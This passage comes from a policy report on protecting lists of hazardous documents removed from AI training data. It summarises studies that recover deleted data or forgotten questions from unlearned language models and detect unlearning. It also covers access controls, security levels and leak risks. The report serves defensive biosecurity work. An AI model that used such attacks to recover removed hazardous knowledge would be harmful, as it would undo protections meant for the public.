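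Removed documents are harder to hide among harmless removals when they are scientific papers. Suppose the developer of the invented 10-million-document collection publishes it both before and after removing the experts' 1,200 documents, 900 of which are hazardous. If the developer also removes 88,800 documents chosen at random, only one in 100 of the missing documents is hazardous, and the collection loses less than 1% of its text. But most of the random documents have nothing to do with the subject, so an attacker who ran the keyword filter from the earlier example over the missing documents would be left with about 8,600, roughly one in ten of them hazardous.

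Removing harmless papers on closely related subjects would hide the list better, but a precise list is meant to preserve that ordinary science. A developer that wants to publish its data should probably publish only one version. If an earlier version is already public, the developer can remove a whole field under a broad rule, so that comparing the two versions reveals little beyond the rule.

Models trained on the old data can also retain what a developer has since removed from it. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" trained on the original dataset, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

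### Inferring the list from a model

Comparing two versions of a model can reveal the data removed between them, much as comparing two averages can reveal a deleted number. If 101 numbers average 50, and the average falls to 49.5 after someone deletes one of them, the deleted number must have been 100. A model is a much more complicated summary of its training data than an average is of a set of numbers.

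Three studies assume that an attacker can examine a model before and after a deletion. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the attacker can reconstruct a deleted record. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an attacker who already has a record can tell that the developer deleted it. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the attacker can complete deleted passages of text. Two other studies, both of language models, attack only the unlearned version. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that a model has undergone unlearning. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the questions that a model has learned not to answer.

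| Study | What the attacker has | What the attacker finds out | Success | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Parameters of both versions, and similar public data | The deleted record | Near-perfect for linear regression | Linear models and image models with about 40,000 parameters |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Output probabilities of both versions, and similar data | Whether the developer deleted a known record | 0.51 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing | Small classifiers and image networks |
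| Wu and colleagues | Word probabilities of both versions, and the first half of each passage | The second half, word for word | 7.5% to 44% of passages | Language models with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters |
| Chen, Pal and colleagues | Text answers, and a detector trained on both versions of the model | Whether the model has undergone unlearning | 54% to 100%, where 50% is guessing | Language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters |
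| Au and colleagues | Text answers, and questions the model still answers | The forgotten name and the questions about it | The name every time, and 86% to 95% of the questions | Language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |

The first two studies did not test language models. Bertran and colleagues fully retrained their models without the deleted record, so a more thorough deletion would not have prevented the attack. But they deleted one record at a time, and removing hazardous text may involve millions of documents. In the example of the average, deleting many numbers at once would reveal only their total. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that their attack still worked when they deleted a group of records together, but their attack recognises a known record, which is easier than reconstructing an unknown one.

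Their experiments also give some idea of what a hazard classifier might reveal about its training documents. When the attacker had only one version of a classifier, a standard attack mostly did little better than guessing, with scores between 0.46 and 0.63 on the scale in the table. When the attacker had versions from before and after a deletion, the score for one decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, rose from 0.50 to 0.88. A developer may therefore reveal more by giving outsiders a new version of its classifier whenever it corrects the labels than by sharing a single version. The classifiers in these tests sorted personal records and small images, so the results for text could be different.

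Showing users only the classifier's decision, without probabilities, prevented this attack, but the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a later attack that needs only the decision. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a model, also prevented the first attack, although *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that it makes the model perform worse.

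Wu and colleagues' tests included text from WMDP. The attack recovered 19.2% of the missing second halves exactly from their smaller model, compared with 6.9% when the attacker had only the earlier version. For the larger model, the figures were 7.5% and 5.0%. The attacker needs the first half of each passage, and someone who has half of a published paper can usually find the rest. For public literature, the attack would be more useful for confirming that a suspected document was on the list. It is more serious for private text that exists nowhere else, such as hazardous examples a developer has generated. Developers can prevent the comparison by withholding one of the versions, but not after releasing the original model's weights, because users keep copies.

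An attacker can sometimes detect unlearning without the original model. Chen, Pal and colleagues found that models treated with RMU, WMDP's unlearning method, often answered questions about the forgotten subject with incoherent text. Answers on unrelated subjects were less revealing. From those, the smallest RMU model was detected only 54% of the time, but the largest was detected 96% of the time. A second method, NPO, was even easier to detect, with 99% to 100% accuracy on the smallest model. Detecting unlearning shows an attacker which models might be worth retraining to recover lost knowledge, but it does not reveal what is on the list.

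The same study ran a test closer to recovering the list. Using the probabilities behind a model's answers, the researchers could tell questions about the forgotten subject from unrelated ones more than 70% of the time, in a test split evenly between the two. An attacker could use this method to check suspected topics one by one. It would be slow and unreliable for finding a single hazardous paper, but could roughly identify the headings of a topic outline.

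Au and colleagues went furthest in recovering the forgotten questions themselves. The models they tested had learned to refuse questions about one person, or about the link between two organisations or people, while still answering other questions. Unexpected refusals pointed to the forgotten names. Between 58% and 68% of the questions the attack reconstructed were in the forget set, so an attacker would also get many false leads. In one group of tests, the attack recovered 96% of the forgotten questions even though the models revealed none of the answers.

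The tests favoured the attacker because every forgotten name also appeared in questions that the model still answered, so the attacker could choose from 24 to 223 candidates. For hazardous biology, the public control lists would supply many of the names but not the most sensitive entries on an expert list, and an attacker could not test a name they had not thought of. The study is a preprint that used small sets of test questions and did not include RMU.

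One of the unlearning methods Au and colleagues attacked was harder to detect because the model responded to forgotten names much like names it had never known. The full attack still found the names every time. A developer could go further and make the model unlearn a whole field so that no single item stands out, though this would remove more harmless knowledge. A developer that hosts the model can also watch for users who systematically test long lists of topics, since the attack took between 500 and 5,000 questions.

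Filtering the training data should leave fewer traces, because the developer never trains a version with the hazardous knowledge. Publishing an otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison, as EleutherAI did in *Deep Ignorance*, removes this advantage and would be unwise for a real target list. Even without such a model, an attacker could compare a filtered model with another company's model of similar ability, although the two would differ for many other reasons. These studies did not test such comparisons, and all their models are much smaller than today's leading systems.

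### Lawful disclosure

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. A list that a company sends to a government evaluator can become an agency record, although the act does not cover files that only the company holds. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government, which would probably protect the company's list. That exemption would not cover a list written by the government's own experts, so to withhold it the agency would have to classify it or rely on another exemption. A label such as "sensitive but unclassified" does not create an exemption. The agency also could not count on a court accepting that harmless items become sensitive when combined, given the 1976 ruling on report titles.

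In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. A publisher suing a developer over copyright might ask for the documents removed from the training data, since these show what the developer originally collected. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a protective order limiting who sees trade secrets, for example to the lawyers and their experts. Such an order would keep the list from the public, but the additional people who received it might have no experience with hazardous biology. The developer could ask the judge to allow inspection only on the developer's premises.

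A developer that expects to be sued must preserve relevant evidence, which may include flagged documents it had planned to destroy after training. A developer that deletes such files on a fixed schedule, set before any dispute, will usually have fewer of them when a claim arrives.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training. According to the act's introductory text, the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed and should take account of trade secrets. In practice, these summaries disclose very little about what developers removed, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 would not help an attacker.

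The act requires more detail in the technical documentation that most of these developers must prepare for regulators, including how they cleaned and filtered their data. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but Article 78 requires officials to keep it confidential. Developers can probably describe their filtering methods as required without attaching their blocklists or seed corpora.

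## Who may hold a list, and under what access rules

Confidentiality rules limit what a developer has to disclose, but they don't determine who should hold removal materials. Developers are the obvious holders because each needs some of these materials to run its filter. A government body, an independent non-profit or an industry association could instead keep the full set and decide who sees which part.

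### The possible holders

| Holder | Expertise | Security | Legal power | Accountability | Exposure to theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer | Strong on filtering, often thinner on weapons | Varies by company | Contracts and trade-secret law | Mainly to owners | One target per developer |
| Government body | Weapons specialists with access to secret knowledge | Potentially the highest | Classification and criminal penalties | To legislators, auditors and courts | One target, attractive to foreign states |
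| Independent non-profit | Can recruit specialists | Limited by its budget | Contracts only | To its board and funders | One target, perhaps lightly defended |
| Industry association | Pooled from its members | As good as the weakest member with a copy | Rules that bind members only | To its members | Every member with a copy |

Developers know their own training data and can correct a filter quickly, but usually no outsider has to approve what they remove. Some also have lax security. *Security*, a talk on protecting AI models, reports that researchers sometimes still keep model weights on their laptops. A target list could easily end up there too.

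The chance of a leak also rises with the number of holders, as it does when a list is divided among several experts. Moving the master copy to a central body reduces this risk only if developers can then work without their own copies, because otherwise the central body is one more target.

A government can punish leakers and call on people who already work on weapons, but it is still vulnerable to theft. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists several US intelligence agencies alongside Google and Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. Governments can also be slow and opaque. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US National Institutes of Health controls access to human genetic data through committees of its own employees. The committees can take months,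 scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and appeals are difficult or impossible. An official list would also carry the kind of government endorsement that worried critics of the 2010 cable leak.

A non-profit can be more neutral, but it has to build its security from scratch. The National Academies, private American bodies that advise the government on science, keep controlled government information on a separate computer system. Staff may not send it through ordinary email or put it on USB drives. A small biosecurity group could copy these rules, though running a separate system would take a larger share of its budget than it does of the Academies'.

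Industry associations depend on their members' voluntary cooperation. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of companies that make DNA to order, promoted checks on customers and orders. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, these efforts remained largely voluntary for decades, with no binding enforcement. An association of AI companies would also have difficulty enforcing its rules on a developer that refused to join, or that joined, received the list and then left.

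Splitting the materials looks better than giving everything to one of these holders. Each developer could keep only what its filter needs, while an independent body keeps the expert labels and withheld test questions for audits. A developer then could not quietly change the standard others judge it by, and a thief would have to break into two places to get everything.

### What each control prevents

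Vetting keeps out people with no good reason to see the materials. NCSES, the US government's centre for science and engineering statistics, lends restricted data only to qualified organisations in the United States. Applicants must submit a research plan, a security plan, a signed licence and affidavits of nondisclosure. The centre's procedures also include on-site inspections. Vetting offers less protection when an honest applicant later accepts a bribe or loses a laptop.

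Separating roles prevents the same person from approving a request, opening the file and erasing the evidence. A holder can also require two people to be present whenever the file is open. If 1% of staff would leak the list, and the two people decide independently, only one pair in 10,000 would consist of two leakers. The real protection is weaker because friends may conspire rather than decide independently. Compulsory holidays also help, because a colleague who takes over the work may notice something odd.

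A secure research environment prevents bulk copying. Approved users run their code where the data is stored, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, which gives researchers access to English health records, works this way. An auditor could use such a system to count how many harmless papers a filter removed and take away only the totals. But the auditor could still remember a topic heading, so the environment protects a seed corpus much better than it protects a short outline.

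Logs record who opened a file and when. They rarely stop a theft, but they deter people who expect investigators to read them, and software that monitors them can raise an alarm while a theft is under way. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of suspicious downloads in the week before an employee leaves. Download limits slow copying, which leaves more time to detect a theft. Copying the hypothetical 1,200-document expert list would take 24 days at 50 entries a day, but only one unremarkable session without a limit.

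The holder of a list can identify who leaked it by marking each copy. For example, the holder could add a different selection from ten harmless decoy papers to each copy. Each decoy is either present or absent, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinct copies. Because the mark is in the entries, it survives if the leaker retypes the list, unlike a hidden mark in the file. However, two recipients who compare copies can delete the entries on which they differ, and someone who knows a colleague's decoys could frame that colleague. The filter would also remove a few harmless papers, which seems a minor loss.

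Expiry dates prevent forgotten copies of a list from piling up on old laptops and shared drives. They don't protect against anyone who has photographed the screen. Expiry suits an auditor who needs the materials for a month, but not a developer that has to filter new data every week.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which are closer to a target list than model weights are. The levels are cumulative, and the last column gives some of the measures the 2026 report adds at each.

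| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, staff training, exit procedures |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Formal compartments, no removable storage, monitoring of unusual staff behaviour |
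| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Disconnected networks, two-person access, expiring copies, planted false details |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, security-cleared staff, no remote work |

RAND says SL1 to SL4 should "likely" stop most or all of the attacks described, but only that one could plausibly claim this for SL5. The levels rest largely on expert judgement. The twenty specialists who contributed to the 2026 report mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about whether the costlier measures at higher levels were worthwhile.

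A list is much harder to keep from leaking than model weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a company can watch for large transfers. The invented expert list, at an assumed 200 bytes per entry, would take up 240 kilobytes, about four million times less than one terabyte. People can also pass on part of a list in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered human sources, including employees who talk carelessly, the most important threat to this kind of information.

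In some ways a list is easier to guard than a model. A commercial model has to be online for its customers, but a developer can keep its target list offline between training runs. Far fewer people need to read the list than need to use the model, and most engineers can run a filter based on it without seeing the entries.

The appropriate security level also depends on who is likely to steal the list. SL4 and SL5 are designed to stop capable states, which probably know much of the hazardous literature already and so have the least to gain from the list itself. Terrorist groups and disgruntled employees have more to gain or more opportunity, and both fall under SL3, so SL3 seems a reasonable minimum for a precise list or a seed corpus. A state could still steal a list and publish it to embarrass its owner, which would benefit small groups. Hazardous text that a developer has generated and that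 exists nowhere else would justify at least some SL4 measures, especially disconnected storage and two-person access.

A developer should choose the security level for its removal materials separately from the level for its weights. RAND points out that guarding weights is pointless once a developer has published them. But publication makes the seed corpus more sensitive, because a thief could then fine-tune the published model on the stolen corpus. Such a developer may need SL3 for its removal materials even though its weights need no protection.

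### A working example at IBBIS

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to recognise dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported that open-source AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that this software did not reliably detect them. According to Microsoft's account of the work, *The Paraphrase Project*, the team tested and patched the software with four DNA companies. The patches greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to still work.

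The researchers then had a set of redesigned sequences and a record of which ones had escaped detection. Defenders could use these to test their software, but an attacker could use them to find orders that a company with unpatched software would accept. The team published the findings and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. IBBIS was an obvious choice because it works on screening. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* traces it to a 2020 call by the World Economic Forum and the Nuclear Threat Initiative for a common screening system, and IBBIS launched in 2024. According to *Closing the implementation gap*, it also offers free screening software and leads a consortium on screening standards.

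The arrangement sorts the material into tiers by hazard, with low-risk summaries at the bottom, sensitive technical data in the middle, and the software that produced the redesigned sequences at the top. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on. IBBIS can release material openly once it is no longer hazardous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

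Microsoft says in *When AI Meets Biology* that it gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. The arrangement was modelled on a study of AI at Stanford University that is funded for as long as the university exists. An endowment matters because a holder that runs out of money may stop checking applicants or lose track of its files. IBBIS also does not have to please Microsoft every year to keep the programme going. Microsoft believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access as a way of handling an information hazard.

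Access tiers let the holder give each applicant only what their work requires. A historian of biosecurity might need a summary, while a DNA company testing its screening needs the sequences. For a target list, the lowest tier could contain the number of documents removed from each field, the middle tier the topic outline, and the top tier the seed corpus and generated text.

Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS is a co-author of the *Science* paper, so a critic who wants to check its results has to apply to an organisation that helped produce them. A review committee made up mostly of outsiders, or a right of appeal to another body, would reduce this conflict of interest.

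Later release is also easier to justify for a record of what DNA screening software missed than for a target list. Once every DNA company has installed a patch, the record is of little use to an attacker. The record stays dangerous if some companies never install the patch, and screening has been largely voluntary. A target list has no equivalent of a patch, so its top tier might have to stay closed indefinitely.

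The team used the same arrangement for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which put four recently patched tools through a harder test. Two performed well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the others improved. The paper gives each tool's overall accuracy but identifies the tools only by number. The files showing which sequences each tool flagged are available on request through IBBIS. SecureBio handles most of BioTIER's prompts in a similar way, but releases them itself.

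### The Biosecurity Data Levels proposal

IBBIS decides case by case about material from particular studies. In February 2026 Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a general system for data on pathogens, with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL-0 to BDL-4). The system sorts data by the capability a model could be expected to gain from training on them. The levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

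| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Check on users | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing listed below; this covers most biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access | Logs, download limits, alerts for unusual use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, marked copies |
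| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the specific use | Secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants more dangerous than known natural forms, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | Recorded origin of data, facial recognition |

The controls would apply only to newly created data, so they would not cover the published papers that most target lists point to. This limit is realistic, since nobody can recall sequences that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded. Restrictions would end for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because fast sharing would then save lives.

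An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting any, and local or regional committees would check their classifications within a guaranteed time. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike many earlier American rules, these would cover private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that in the long run the system will work only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

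Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that without expert guidance on which data are risky, some developers make their best guess and leave out viral data altogether. The proposal responds to this problem, but its definitions are still vague. They cover data "reasonably anticipated" to give a model some capability, and the proposal itself criticises American research policy for using the same phrase. The board would have to replace it with named virus families and quantities of data.

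The criterion also rests on the assumption that a model will need measurements of what a virus does, not just its genetic sequence, to predict dangerous traits. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore rank such measurements above bare sequences. They acknowledge that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive. If that becomes common, the data in the lower levels will be more dangerous than its ranking implies.

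Among removal materials, the criterion suits a seed corpus, because a developer can measure what a model gains by training on it. It fails for a list of titles, which would rank near the bottom because it would teach a model almost nothing, yet could save a person hundreds of hours of searching. Anyone adapting the levels to lists would also need to consider what a human reader gains.

### Legal limits on who may see a list

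Export law can restrict sharing even within a company. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, but a company may need a licence before a biologist on a work visa can open a controlled file. Sending the same file to an organisation in Geneva would also be an export.

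The regulations do not cover published information, so a bare list of published papers probably falls outside them. Unpublished notes explaining how the papers fit together might be covered. A developer could reduce the legal risk by keeping such notes in a separate file, which is also sensible for security, and by taking legal advice before experts start writing.

Government classification restricts access far more. Under Executive Order 13526, a reader must be officially found eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the information. US agencies normally clear only citizens, which would exclude many people who work on AI. Developers must also process classified information on approved systems, so they could not load a classified blocklist onto an ordinary training cluster.

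The order does not cover a biology list that a company writes for its own use, but the Atomic Energy Act may cover a nuclear weapons list. The Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons unless the government has released it, and the government has argued that this applies even to information that private citizens produce. If a developer writes its own nuclear weapons list, its staff could therefore be legally barred from sharing it.

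Classification also discourages some researchers from doing the work. The National Academies describe nuclear weapons designers as, in effect, a "closed society", because the work needs a special clearance that few scientists have. Universities protect their students from such secrecy. The University of Iowa's *Principles Governing Access to Research Information* (2024) bars students from writing a thesis that requires restrictions on openness, unless the provost grants an exception. Staff and postdoctoral researchers on classified projects must be told in writing that they may be unable to publish. Young scientists who need publications to get a job have good reason to avoid such projects, so a classified list would be made without their expertise.

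### What restriction costs

The National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) calls openness and communication foundations of modern science, because new ideas depend on access to other people's work. Finding mistakes depends on it too. Suppose a list contains a serious error and each reader has a 10% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one reader notices is 41% with five readers and 99.5% with fifty. But if each reader also has a 1% chance of leaking the list, going from five readers to fifty raises the chance of a leak from about 5% to almost 40%.

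These figures assume that readers act independently. People with the same training and employer tend to miss the same things, so five insiders would probably do worse than 41%. Adding more colleagues from the same team would raise the risk of a leak without finding many more errors. A holder can improve the odds of finding errors by choosing readers from different fields and countries, and can lower each reader's chance of leaking by having them work in a secure environment.

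Restriction also favours rich institutions. A large university has lawyers to negotiate a licence and staff to write a security plan, while a small laboratory in a poorer country may have neither. Rules like those of NCSES exclude foreign organisations and independent researchers, whatever their reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that secure research environments are expensive, especially those with enough computing power to train AI models. They want the US Congress to pay for building a shared one, though user fees might cover its running costs. Fees would restore some of the inequality unless poorer users paid less.

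The people left out may be the ones who would notice the most harmful mistakes. A doctor in a country where a disease is common would quickly see that a filter had removed ordinary advice on treating it, but a reviewer in California might not. Holders could reserve places for them on review panels and pay for their travel and secure access, which would cost far less than retraining a model after users discover the gap.

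## Sharing a list with other developers, governments and evaluators

The outsiders with the best reasons to ask for a developer's list are other developers, government agencies and the evaluators who check its models. Sharing the list with any of them could make the removal more useful or more credible, but it would also create another place from which the list could leak.

### Why one developer's gap matters to the others

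An attacker needs only one capable model that has the knowledge, so if seven developers remove it and an eighth does not know to, the attacker will use the eighth developer's model. Refusals have the same weakness. Marshall and colleagues gave 52 models BioTIER's 398 restricted prompts and found only 10 that every model refused in at least seven out of ten runs. In July 2026 they retested four leading closed models, which together still answered about 60% of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 was strict enough to add nothing to that total, but this would have done little to stop an attacker who was willing to switch models.

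Small developers would gain the most from a shared list. A company with a few dozen engineers may not employ a biosecurity specialist. Without help, it will probably skip the removal or compile a crude list from public sources. A larger developer could offer to filter the small company's data instead of sharing the list, but the small company could still learn about the list's contents by comparing the filtered data with its original.

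Developers who share a list also share its mistakes, which can help or hurt depending on the kind of mistake. Suppose that any list has a 20% chance of omitting a particular hazardous method, and that an attacker needs only one model from which the method wasn't removed. If eight developers write their lists independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one list omits the method, compared with 20% if all eight use the same list.

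Separate lists, however, do less harm than a shared list when harmless knowledge is removed by mistake. Suppose each list has a 20% chance of wrongly including a useful medical treatment. With eight independent lists, the chance that all eight models lack the treatment is about one in 390,000, so a doctor can nearly always find it by trying another model. With a shared list, there is a 20% chance that no model has it. A shared list therefore needs more outside review than a private one, mainly to protect ordinary users.

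These figures are invented and are based on the assumption that developers make mistakes independently, which they probably don't. Most of the 52 models, which came from ten developers, answered every prompt in the theme that Marshall and colleagues anonymised. Companies can evidently share a gap that no single company caused. Marshall and colleagues warn that uniform safeguards could create more shared gaps, and recommend revising the categories regularly and testing them with varied attacks.

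### The chance of a leak

Suppose that each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the list in any year, and that a leak by one holder has no bearing on whether another leaks. The chance of at least one leak is then:

*1 − 0.99^(holders × years)*

| Holders | Chance of at least one leak in five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 18.2% |
| 8 | 33.1% |
| 20 | 63.4% |

The 1% rate is invented because nobody has measured the real one, and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent. Holders also differ in how well they protect their files. If seven of the eight have a 1% yearly chance of a leak and the last has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak within five years rises from 33.1% to 58.5%. The weak holder alone has a 41% chance of leaking the list in that time, more than eight careful holders have together.

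Sharing a supplier lowers the chance of at least one leak if each holder's total risk stays the same. Suppose half of each holder's 1% risk comes from a cloud company that all eight use, so that one break-in there exposes every copy. The chance of at least one leak then falls to 20.2%, because some otherwise separate leaks now happen together. At a fixed rate per holder, the chance ranges from 4.9%, if all eight always leak at the same time, to 39.2%, if no two ever do. Assuming that holders leak independently is therefore close to assuming the worst case for identical copies.

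A shared supplier is much more dangerous if the holders have different parts of the list. Eight independent holders have almost no chance of all leaking within five years, but with the shared cloud company, the chance of losing all eight parts at once is at least 2.5%.

A determined attacker is a bigger problem than a shared supplier. Such an attacker needs only one copy and will look for the holder with the weakest security, so average security is irrelevant. A list endorsed by eight leading developers is also a more attractive target than one company's private file. If the added interest doubled each holder's yearly risk of a leak to 2%, the chance of at least one leak over five years would be 55.4%.

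A holder can offset part of this risk by sharing a simplified, less harmful version of the list. Suppose this version would do a tenth as much harm if it leaked. Eight copies of it would create an expected harm of about 3.3% of the harm from leaking the original, compared with 4.9% for a single copy of the original. However, it is difficult to produce a simplified version that still works.

### Nuclear indicators for Anthropic

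The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which designs and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has done something similar. In April 2024 it began testing whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet for nuclear purposes. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

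After a year of tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. They turned the indicators into a classifier that screens conversations with Claude.

Checking the classifier was harder, because the agency could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, whose staff checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and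 repeated the process.

In preliminary tests the classifier detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Anthropic is too optimistic in taking the absence of false alarms as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussion. The three percentages can all be correct only if about 73% of the prompts were worrying, which would leave roughly 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, or almost 40,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic later found some false alarms in real use.

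The detection rate is also limited evidence because the indicators and the examples behind the test prompts came from the same agency. The test could not reveal a danger that the agency had left out, whether by oversight or because it was too secret to mention. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it. The deployed classifier also caught worrying prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running, and this is better evidence that it works.

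The case shows that specialists with secret knowledge can help a developer without revealing the secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, based on workshops with nuclear security experts, also concludes that they can tell developers about credible threats without revealing sensitive details. But indicators that are specific enough to flag a conversation may be too general to choose documents for removal. A developer can check a flagged conversation further, but can only restore a document wrongly removed from the training data by training a new model.

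Anthropic said it would share its approach with the forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, so that others could build similar classifiers. If the agency gave every developer the same indicators, its experts would do the difficult writing and no developer would need the classified original. Every developer would then also depend on the agency's judgement.

### Microsoft's early warnings

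Since 2008, Microsoft has shared another kind of dangerous list through its Active Protections Program. It tells selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the patches, so that the companies can prepare protection for their customers. It has sometimes included proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Defenders use the code to test their protection, but hackers can adapt it for attacks.

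In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and breached more than 400 government agencies and companies. The victims included the US National Nuclear Security Administration, according to *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, which denied involvement.

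The suspicion of a leak rests mainly on timing. BusinessWorld's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, a Reuters report, says Microsoft notified its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July. ProPublica reports that Microsoft released a patch the next day, but the hackers got round it. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought it most likely that someone in the programme had used the information. But the flaw had already been demonstrated at a contest in May, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, so the attackers may have learned of it another way.

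Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details, but said publicly only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The attacks and the notification dates are established, but it is unproven that the details leaked from the programme.

In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, of breaking its nondisclosure agreement and exposing a major flaw in Windows. In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking information about flaws in its Exchange email servers. TechCentral reports that Microsoft had told its most trusted partners about one critical flaw around 18 February that year, about two weeks before it released the patch. Since 2021 Chinese law has required companies to report any flaw they identify to a government ministry within 48 hours.

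After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to partners in countries with such reporting laws. It said they would instead get a more general written description with the patches. Microsoft now gives these partners general information six hours before the patches come out. Other partners can get guidance 24 hours or five days ahead, depending on their record. All applicants must disclose any duty to report flaws to someone else.

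This last rule is worth copying for removal materials, because a promise of secrecy is of little use if the recipient's government can demand the file. The Chinese law covers software flaws, so it would not apply to a list of biology papers. The sender would still need to check what other laws apply in each recipient's country, including the United States. Four of the ten developers in the BioTIER tests are Chinese, so the removal would have a gap without them, but sharing the list with them would expose it to another government.

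Microsoft reduced its risk by giving some partners less detail about flaws and less notice before a patch. Shorter notice works because a flaw is much less useful to attackers once customers have installed the patch. A target list has no equivalent of a patch, so the sender can only reduce the detail, for example by sending topic headings and withholding the seed corpus.

Microsoft also requires partners to report, 30 days after each monthly release, which flaws they built protection against, and can suspend those that do too little. The owner of a target list could ask recipients to confirm that they had used it in a filter, and withdraw access from any that had not. This would remove copies that add risk but don't help make any model safer. Marking each copy would also help to trace leaks, since Microsoft has not publicly identified a source even after an attack with hundreds of victims.

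### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

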